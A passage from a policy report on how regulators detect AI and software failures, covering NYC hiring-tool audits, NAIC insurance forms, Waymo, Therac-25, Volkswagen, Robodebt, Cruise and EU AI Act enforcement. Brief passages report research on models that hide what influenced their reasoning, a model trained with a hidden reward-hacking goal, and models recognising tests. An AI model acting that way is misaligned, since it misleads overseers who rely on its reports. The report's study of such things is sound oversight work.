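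DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

If all 17 were real violations and DCWP's single finding was one of them, the agency caught about 6% of them. But the Comptroller called them only potential violations, and if half weren't real, DCWP would have caught about 12%. Some of the gap may come from differences in how strictly the two teams read the rules, as with the food inspectors in King County, though a gap this large is hard to explain by strictness alone.

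DCWP's staff had an easier task than most inspectors. The documents were public, the staff could review them without being rushed, and the 32 companies came from lists already compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Those lists contained only companies that had posted an audit, so the review could not have included a company that used a hiring tool and posted nothing, which is the most basic violation.

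DCWP had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but according to DLA Piper, its staff used neither when they decided whether companies had broken the law. Staff may have seen nothing odd in the documents and so not thought to ask an expert. DCWP said it relied mainly on complaints because it was short of resources.

Nobody has tested whether the workbook would have helped. But DCWP's staff were new to bias audits, so they probably had more to learn from a written procedure than King County's experienced food inspectors did from their checklist.

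Relying on complaints might have worked if they had reached DCWP, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never got there. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools.

These figures allow a rough estimate for two steps of the detection chain. Suppose DCWP's staff judged complaints no better than they judged the 32 companies. The chance that a telephone complaint about a real violation would reach the agency and lead to a finding would then be

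0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015

or 1.5%. If the city repaired its hotline and did nothing else, the chance would rise to 6%. If it trained its reviewers to perfection but left the hotline alone, it would rise to 25%. This assumes that an applicant complains in the first place, and an applicant who has never heard of the tool won't.

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to reveal any. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Interviews could show how recruiters use a score, which a demonstration might not.

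The agency declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. More oddly, it also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had already found and given to it.

The agency has since gained more money, more staff, a Research and Analytics Division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

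Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. Analysts who can find underpayment in a company's wage records could probably calculate an impact ratio from its hiring records, since both tasks start with complete data. But the division's leader described its future work in terms of wages and hours, so the DoorDash case suggests only that the city could now examine hiring tools, not that it has done so.

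### What employers posted

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tried to measure from outside how many violations there were for DCWP to find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

These numbers don't show that hundreds of employers were breaking the law. If an outsider finds no audit on an employer's website, the employer might not use a hiring tool, might use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or might have put the audit in a hard-to-find part of the site. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

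Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. If 5% of the 267 used tools that the law covers, nearly all of those had complied. If 20% did, about a quarter had. The students' findings are consistent with both possibilities. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer that did use such tools had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which may count as a success for the law but looks the same as a violation to an outsider.

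An inspector with legal powers could settle the matter by asking employers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no powers to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that DCWP has these powers and rarely uses them. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could have written to the other 253 employers at any time.

Employers have a good reason to withhold an audit with bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and publishing the audit could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had removed an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. An agency that reviews only published audits is therefore likely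 to see the better results.

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues from the ACLU and several universities, studied all the published audits the team could find up to early November 2024. The team spent hundreds of hours locating 116 audits in 44 reports, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were that low. The two results are closer than they look. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and every combination of them contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

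1 − (1 − 0.023)^23 ≈ 0.41

Someone could report from nearly the same data that half of the audits show possible bias or that 98% of the ratios are fine. A low ratio for a small group can also be due to chance.

What the audits left out is a bigger problem. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make by supposing that every applicant with missing information belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate must then lie between two limits:

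selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 60 applicants did not give their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, which looks fine. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45/160, or 28%, and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool instead selected all 60 women, the ratio would be 1.31.

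By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Most of the audits used records of actual hiring decisions, but 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

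An official with no training in statistics could have caught some of these oddities. By the law's definition, no impact ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. The usual cause was confusion over which groups to include in the comparison. A ratio above 1 is a good reason to contact the auditor, though it doesn't mean the tool is biased.

A perfect reviewer of these documents would still miss many biased tools. For software that gives candidates a score, the law compares how many people in each group score above the median. Employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation:

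| Who gets through | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median, as in the audit | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| The top 5%, as the employer uses it | 6.1% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

The employer could post the first result, comply fully with the law, and keep using the tool in the second way. An official could not detect the difference from the posted audit, however carefully they read it. They would need the employer's cutoff and its actual decisions, and would still have to ask whether the scores predict who does the job well.

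DCWP's record is a reason to doubt that general inspectors will recognize biased AI without help. Its staff apparently missed defects in published documents they had been asked to check, and finding a biased tool is harder.

### When the insurer fills in the form

State insurance regulators have more access than DCWP's reviewers did, because they already examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers and can demand records. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has written forms for asking insurers about AI. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) named ten states that would try the forms. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Национальная ассоциация страховых комиссаров США тестирует единый подход к ИИ в страховании*, put the number of states at twelve by August.

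The pilot officially started in March, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), and was due to run until the end of September. NAIC has since renamed the forms the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The draft had four parts, called exhibits. The last column of the table below lists records a regulator could use to check the answers.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports | Possible check |
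|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI models it uses in each part of the business, and how many directly affect consumers | Software contracts, interviews with staff |
| B | How it governs AI, as a narrative or a checklist | Minutes, records of models it rejected or withdrew |
| C | Each high-risk model's version, vendor, limitations and testing | Test results, actual decisions |
| D | The data its models use and who supplied it | Data contracts, the data itself |

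A regulator can learn quite a lot from these exhibits. If an insurer lists 12 models that directly affect consumers in Exhibit A but describes only two in Exhibit C, the regulator should ask about the other ten. Insurers also have to give the date they last tested a model, so the regulator can see if a claims model hasn't been tested for three years. Many regulators have presumably never had a list of the AI systems used by the companies they oversee, which makes those systems hard to inspect.

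Asking for the vendor's name and the version number could be especially useful. If five insurers use the same model and one reports that its accuracy has slipped, regulators can follow up with the other four. But that depends on states sharing the answers, and each has its own confidentiality rules.

The weakness is that the insurer decides what counts as high risk. The draft lets regulators ask how it decided, but a model wrongly classed as low risk may never appear in Exhibit C. The checklist version of Exhibit B mostly has the insurer cite the page of its policy that covers each topic, such as how it evaluates the risk of harm to consumers, so an examiner can confirm that the policy covers a topic without learning whether the company follows it.

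An insurer can also give an honest answer that is wrong. The car lenders that had never validated the reasons in their rejection letters could have truthfully described their process on a form like Exhibit B. Some insurers also know little about the tools they use. One company told NAIC that it might be unable to give the details in Exhibit D for systems it licenses from a vendor. In such cases, the regulator reads the insurer's summary of what the vendor chose to disclose.

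New York City has had similar trouble with its own AI. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its departments to report which AI tools they use, and the Comptroller found that the city still has no complete inventory. Insurers have more to lose than city departments do from answering honestly, so their lists may well be incomplete too.

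Insurers also know that regulators may use their answers against them. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises them to treat a request as an early exam-style inquiry that could affect what examiners look at later. The life insurers' trade association, ACLI, asked in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) for voluntary participation, no penalties arising from the pilot, and the removal of Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome.

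The request about penalties has some merit, since a pilot is supposed to test the form and companies will probably admit more if an admission can't hurt them. But if only willing companies take part, regulators will learn only how the form works on insurers that are comfortable answering it. In any case, NAIC has no authority to make states take part, as Pennsylvania's commissioner explained in the minutes published by NAIC (2025). He expected his own state to work with companies case by case.

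Published accounts of the pilot mostly describe how it ran. *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some states used the forms in scheduled examinations and others sent them as one-off questionnaires. In papers for a meeting on 31 August, NAIC (2026) records one regulator's view that the process was effective because the states stayed engaged and worked well together, which doesn't show whether any state found a faulty model.

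In the pilot, the states wanted to know whether the forms help insurers explain their AI and help regulators understand it, and what further training regulators need. These are sensible aims for a first attempt, but none of the stated objectives was to find out how many failures the forms catch. NAIC planned to vote on a final version at its national meeting in November, after two rounds of public comment in the autumn. A vote to adopt it would show that regulators find the forms usable and insurers find them tolerable, but it would be little evidence of whether the forms catch failures.

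A state could get that evidence fairly cheaply. It could pick 20 models at random from those that insurers had classed as low risk, obtain a few thousand decisions from each, and have an analyst look for errors and disparities. If the analyst found serious problems in four of the 20, the insurers' risk ratings would be a poor guide to which models examiners should inspect. If the analyst found none, up to about 14% of such models could still have serious problems, but the state would know more than it does from the forms alone.

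### What the school-bus cameras recorded

People outside the regulator sometimes see an AI failure first. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras meant to catch human drivers who illegally pass a bus while its stop arm is out and children may be crossing. In November 2025 the school district told Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began.

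The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, had opened an inquiry in October after news coverage of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. It then pressed the company for details of the Austin incidents. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own investigation.

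Nobody needed to understand the cars' software to spot these violations, because every driver learns the rule, a single video is enough to show a violation, and the district already had staff reviewing the videos. A rejected job applicant has none of these advantages and may not even know that software made the decision. Outsiders are therefore likely to be much better at spotting a car that passes a school bus than a hiring tool that favors one group.

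The case also makes outsiders look better at catching AI failures than they are, because failures they never see don't become news. Still, it suggests that agencies should ask who already keeps an independent record of what an AI system does. That might be customers who appealed an insurer's claims model and won, or a pharmacist who queried a dose in an AI scribe's notes.

The cameras also kept running after Waymo said it had updated its software to deal with the problem, and the school district counted five more illegal passes. Without the videos, federal investigators would have had to rely much more on the company's own account of whether the update had worked.

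## Cases in which investigators relied on the vendor's explanation

When Waymo told federal investigators that it had updated its software, they could compare its account with a school district's videos. Officials in four earlier cases started with little more than the organization's own account. Three involved ordinary software: the Therac-25 radiation machine, Volkswagen's diesel cars, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. The fourth, the 2023 crash of a Cruise driverless car, involved AI. Officials in all four had the same difficulty as an AI inspector, because the organization that knew the system best also had the most to lose if the system was at fault.

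### The Therac-25 and the suspected switch

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software for many safety checks that separate hardware had performed in earlier machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

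After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient's strange burns in early 1986, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL already knew about the Hamilton overdose, and a patient in Georgia had sued it over another. The Yakima staff found the safety figure persuasive and attributed the burns to "cause unknown".

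FDA could check very little of this at first. It had let the Therac-25 onto the market after a notification procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is equivalent to an existing one. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries to FDA, but hospitals did not. A federal study later found that FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. FDA did audit AECL's modifications after the Hamilton accident, but the switch probably had not caused the accident.

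AECL's safety analysis would not have helped much. It left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

A hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, exposed the problem. In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during treatment. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical fault in the building. Three weeks later the same operator saw the same error message as another patient cried out. Hager had her repeat what she had done until the message came back. She had typed so fast that she corrected an entry from X-ray to electron treatment within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software missed the change. AECL could reproduce the error only after Hager told its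 engineer to type faster. It then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment.

The machine's display had shown the operator less than the actual dose because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. An investigator who relied on the machine's record would have concluded that the first Tyler patient had received about 3% of the prescribed dose.

FDA did much better once it had Hager's evidence. It declared the machine defective within a month and repeatedly sent AECL's repair plan back for more work. When its reviewers asked for a software test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed. One reviewer noticed that the data meant to prove the repair worked proved "the exact opposite". AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The reviewer had found the contradiction by reading the table carefully, without needing the source code.

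In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose at Yakima. The program used a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. If an operator pressed the button at a random moment, the chance of hitting the error was therefore 1 in 256. Even an inspector who knew which button to test, and pressed it 50 times, would probably have missed the error:

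1 − (255/256)^50 ≈ 0.18

An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. FDA therefore insisted on hardware that would stop the beam if the turntable was in the wrong position, whatever the software did. Similarly, when AI regulators can't tell whether a vendor's explanation is right, they can sometimes require a safeguard that will work even if it is wrong, such as a pharmacist's check on every dose that an AI scribe records.

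### Volkswagen's laboratory results

AECL may have believed much of what it told hospitals, but Volkswagen knew that its account was false. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, the application had to include standard emissions test results and to describe and justify every device that altered how the emissions controls worked. The EPA would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason.

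EPA could check the test results and the paperwork, but officials had nothing to question if a manufacturer left a defeat device out of its application. The test procedure was also public, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software that detected when a car was being tested. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars turned their emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The software was in nearly half a million US cars, according to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015).

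The discovery came from outside the certification process. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation to measure what diesel cars emitted in use. They put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They didn't have Volkswagen's code and weren't looking for fraud.

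Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet, but did not admit the cheating until September 2015. In between, according to EPA's notice of violation, it blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, then recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen confessed after EPA and California made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. It later pleaded guilty to charges that included destroying documents, so a request for its internal records might not have revealed the scheme either.

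The road tests showed only that something was wrong, but they gave regulators an emissions figure that any explanation had to account for, and the retest after the recall ruled out one explanation. The regulators could also withhold an approval that Volkswagen badly wanted. An inspector who suspects a problem with an AI system but cannot delay its approval has much less leverage over the vendor.

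EPA soon told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, and NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would stop relying only on laboratory tests. Inspectors of AI systems have an additional reason not to rely only on laboratory tests, since recent models often identify them as possible tests.

### Robodebt and the question of legality

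In 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If the totals differed and the person did not supply payslips or other details, it divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

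This was simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it could be badly wrong. Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she receives benefits. Tax records show that she earned A$26,000, so the system assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), her apparent debt is

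13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

although she owes nothing.

The department maintained that the calculation was sound and that people had a chance to correct it. After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates Australian government agencies, examined the scheme. He had more power than most inspectors, including the power to demand documents, and his staff studied the system's rules. His report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), criticized the department's planning and its treatment of the public. But it accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it calculated them.

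That finding was correct in the narrow sense that the system did the division properly, but it did not address whether the law allowed the department to treat an average as proof of a debt. The department also told the Ombudsman that it had not modeled how many debts were likely to be too high. That disclosure might have prompted him to have a sample recalculated from payslips.

Individual appeals and court cases exposed the gap. In March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, so few people heard about the ruling. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By the time the government settled a class action, the scheme had wrongly claimed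 about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation and withheld 2014 legal advice that averaging was unlawful. Legal power to demand documents is of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know which documents exist. But Robodebt's victims had payslips, and an investigator could have tested the department's account against a few dozen of them without help from its lawyers.

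### What Cruise showed the regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to DMV, Cruise showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened, but that poor internet connections had disrupted playback at some of the meetings with regulators. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although senior managers already knew about it.

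DMV officials had no copy of the video and no other record of the crash to compare it with. The best recording belonged to Cruise, the company under investigation. DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full video. It received the video on 13 October and suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

Engineers who later examined the car's data concluded that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Outsiders would have struggled to work that out without the company's data. But anyone who saw the last part of the video would have known that the car had done something terrible, even without understanding the error. The officials needed to get the complete recording before they heard the company's account, and to ask what the car did after the collision.

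### Auditors chosen by the plant

These cases can't show how often vendors' explanations are wrong. Like Boeing's 737 MAX, they became famous because officials had accepted an explanation that turned out to be false or incomplete. Nobody writes a case study when a hospital asks a manufacturer about an odd reading and gets the right answer. Estimating how often explanations are wrong requires checking a sample that includes ones nobody suspects.

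*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines audits of industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. High-polluting plants there had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor that they chose and paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking and analyzing all the required samples, and some auditors were evidently making up the numbers.

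The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and for the others the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants at the same place.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

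Near the end, engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

Under the old system, the engineers found that 44% of readings across all pollutants were over the limit, while auditors falsely reported a net 29% of all readings as compliant. The auditors were therefore hiding roughly two-thirds (29/44) of the violations. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, which gives a rough estimate of one violation in seven hidden.

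Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose and pay them. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so a training course would probably have changed little. The plants also polluted less in response to the more honest audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% and reports that Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a statewide rule in 2015.

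The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the higher pay. A second engineer could also measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, an advantage that AI regulators often lack. A second auditor of a hiring tool would need the employer's decision data and an agreed method. But employers in New York choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs, and insurers fill in regulators' AI forms themselves. A regulator could recalculate the results in a random 20% of these audits or forms, and tell the companies in advance that it would.

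### When a machine supplies the reason

Many lenders use software that calculates how much each piece of information counted for or against an applicant in a model's decision. An official might use this software to avoid the vendor's bias, but several different answers can be right for the same decision.

A simple model might score applicants by adding their income, in thousands of dollars, to five times their years of credit history. Suppose it rejects someone who earns $30,000 and has three years of history. To identify which factor counted most against this applicant, the software has to compare them with someone else, and the lender chooses who that is.

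| Comparison group | Group's average | Effect of income | Effect of credit history | Main reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $50,000, 5 years | 30 − 50 = −20 | 5 × (3 − 5) = −10 | Low income |
| Approved applicants | $55,000, 12 years | 30 − 55 = −25 | 5 × (3 − 12) = −45 | Short credit history |

Both explanations correctly describe the same decision by the same model. But a short credit history is common among young people and recent immigrants, so a lender worried about a discrimination claim might prefer to compare the applicant with all applicants and attribute the decision to income.

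*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows that popular explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision, and that the reasons also depend on technical settings the company chooses. This ambiguity does little harm when engineers use the methods to improve their own model, because they have no motive to prefer one answer. In a dispute, however, the company picks the explanation and has an interest in the outcome, and the person who receives the explanation usually can't tell what the alternatives were. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation would learn more by testing the model directly.

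Such explanations can still be useful. If a lender has to choose its method and comparison group in advance, and use them for every applicant, it can't pick a convenient reason for each case. An examiner can also change the stated factor and see whether the decision changes. If the model would still reject the applicant with an income of $60,000, "low income" is at best an incomplete reason.

Language models can also explain themselves in fluent prose, which is probably more tempting to believe. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse. An inspector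 who wants to know whether an applicant's name affected a decision should change the name and run the application again, rather than ask the model.

### Outputs, records and inside access

How much of a vendor's account an inspector can check depends on what evidence the inspector can get. An inspector who has only a system's outputs can establish that it does harm and often how frequently. The West Virginia researchers, for example, needed only to measure the exhaust. Outputs are also the hardest evidence for a vendor to control, if the inspector collects them from customers or in normal use.

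An inspector who can run the software still has to think of the right comparison. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US government's standards institute regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years without comparing error rates across demographic groups. After outside researchers published an audit that did, the institute made the comparison and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Checking outputs also reveals little about failures that occur only under unusual conditions, such as the Therac-25's one-in-256 failure.

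Records can show what the company knew, when it knew it and which version of the system was running. The version matters because a vendor may have replaced the model between the harm and the inspection. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in their own decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The proposal would also require a new public procedure for any significant change to the model. Regulators could ask companies for similar files. An inspector could then at least check whether the model in a demonstration was the one that had rejected the applicant.

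Such a file is only as good as what the company puts in it. Raji and colleagues note that for medical devices that use AI, the FDA has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks, which are often based on limited data from past cases. Sometimes the record doesn't exist. When hospitals asked AECL for a printed log to help diagnose faults, the company replied that the Therac-25 did not have enough memory.

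Inside access means the inspector can examine the code, the model's internal calculations or its training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much this can add. The researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

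This comes close to testing inspectors on a fault they have never seen. But there were only four teams, so the difference may partly reflect who was on them. The participants were also AI researchers who knew that something was wrong with the model. A general inspector with the same access might not know where to begin.

Access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee an answer either. In 1987 and 1988 a consultant inspected the Therac-25's code for AECL. The consultant found no faulty path through the program for two of the most dangerous functions, but could not express much confidence in its reliability because the code was complicated and time was short. AECL added independent hardware safeguards for both functions. A modern AI model has billions of internal values instead of a few thousand lines of code, so an inspector who finds no fault inside one should be at least as cautious.

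Direct public involvement in testing is also expensive. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft and company accounts, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that need inside access, and think this could require hundreds of staff in the United States or the European Union. They suggest private auditors could do more of the routine work under public supervision. The study looked at who performs audits in each industry and did not measure which arrangement catches more failures, so their case for this division of work rests mainly on argument.

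Most inspectors will not need inside access for most visits. An inspector can check whether an AI scribe recorded the right drug by comparing the note with the recording. Inside access is justified when the harm would be severe and outputs can't provide the answer, for example when a vendor claims to have eliminated a dangerous behavior that appeared only once in 100,000 cases.

### Treating the explanation as a prediction

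Inspectors still have good reason to listen to vendors. Vendors know more about their systems than anyone else, and most of what they say is probably true. After blaming the hardware for a week, AECL's engineers found the counter that returned to zero. Hospital physicists could not have found it in the code, which AECL would not let them see. A regulator that ignored vendors would understand less and take longer to get dangerous systems repaired.

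The mistake in these cases was accepting an explanation before anyone had tested it. If AECL's theory about the switch was right, engineers should have been able to make the switch fail in the same way, but they couldn't. Volkswagen's recall implied that the updated cars would be cleaner, but California found that they were not clean enough. The Australian department's calculations implied that payslips would roughly confirm the debts. Officials could have compared AECL's theory with the engineers' results, and the debts with payslips, much earlier and with little technical knowledge.

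An inspector can handle an AI vendor's explanation in the same way. Suppose a vendor says its scribe recorded the wrong drug because the consulting room was noisy. The inspector can ask for the scribe's error rate in quiet rooms, choose some quiet recordings without the vendor's help, and run them through the same version of the software. If the scribe still records the wrong drugs, noise can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't, the vendor may well be right, and the inspector will have evidence beyond the vendor's word.

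## What agencies report about their staff, courses and tools

Testing a vendor's explanation requires people who have time and know what to ask for. In the European Union, many of them will work for the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the 2024 AI Act. Nearly all the evidence about the authorities' readiness comes from governments and the authorities themselves. It covers staff, courses and tools, but hardly ever what inspectors miss.

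### Two thousand authorities, or 41

In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS reaches that total by including the bodies that already police 38 categories of product, such as toys, lifts and fireworks. The AI Act concerns them when one of those products contains AI. CMS's examples include a recycling agency in Greece, a workplace safety office in northern Finland and an inspectorate in Madeira.

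In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, mostly by looking for laws and decrees that gave a body a role under the Act. That count is probably too low, because Ireland alone has designated 15, according to a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

The larger number better reflects who will encounter the failures. If a talking toy gives a child dangerous advice, the official who examines it will probably be someone who learned to check toys for small parts and toxic paint. It is harder for a country to train staff well at every office that inspects products than at one central authority.

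*Article 70*, the European Commission's consolidated text of that part of the Act, requires each country to give its authorities enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Staff must also know the relevant standards and laws. Few people know all of this, so authorities will presumably divide the expertise among a team. Article 70 sets no minimum number of staff and no test of what they understand.

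Lawmakers were more specific about the bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, those bodies apply for approval by type of AI, and one code covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. Inspectors have no equivalent codes, so an authority could meet its legal duty by employing experts on credit scoring but nobody who has examined an AI agent.

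The Act lets authorities demand a system's source code in some circumstances. CMS, a law firm that advises companies, doubts that most authorities could understand the code and thinks such demands would nearly always be disproportionate. One might expect that view from a firm with such clients, but its doubt about the authorities' expertise is reasonable.

### Which countries have named their authorities

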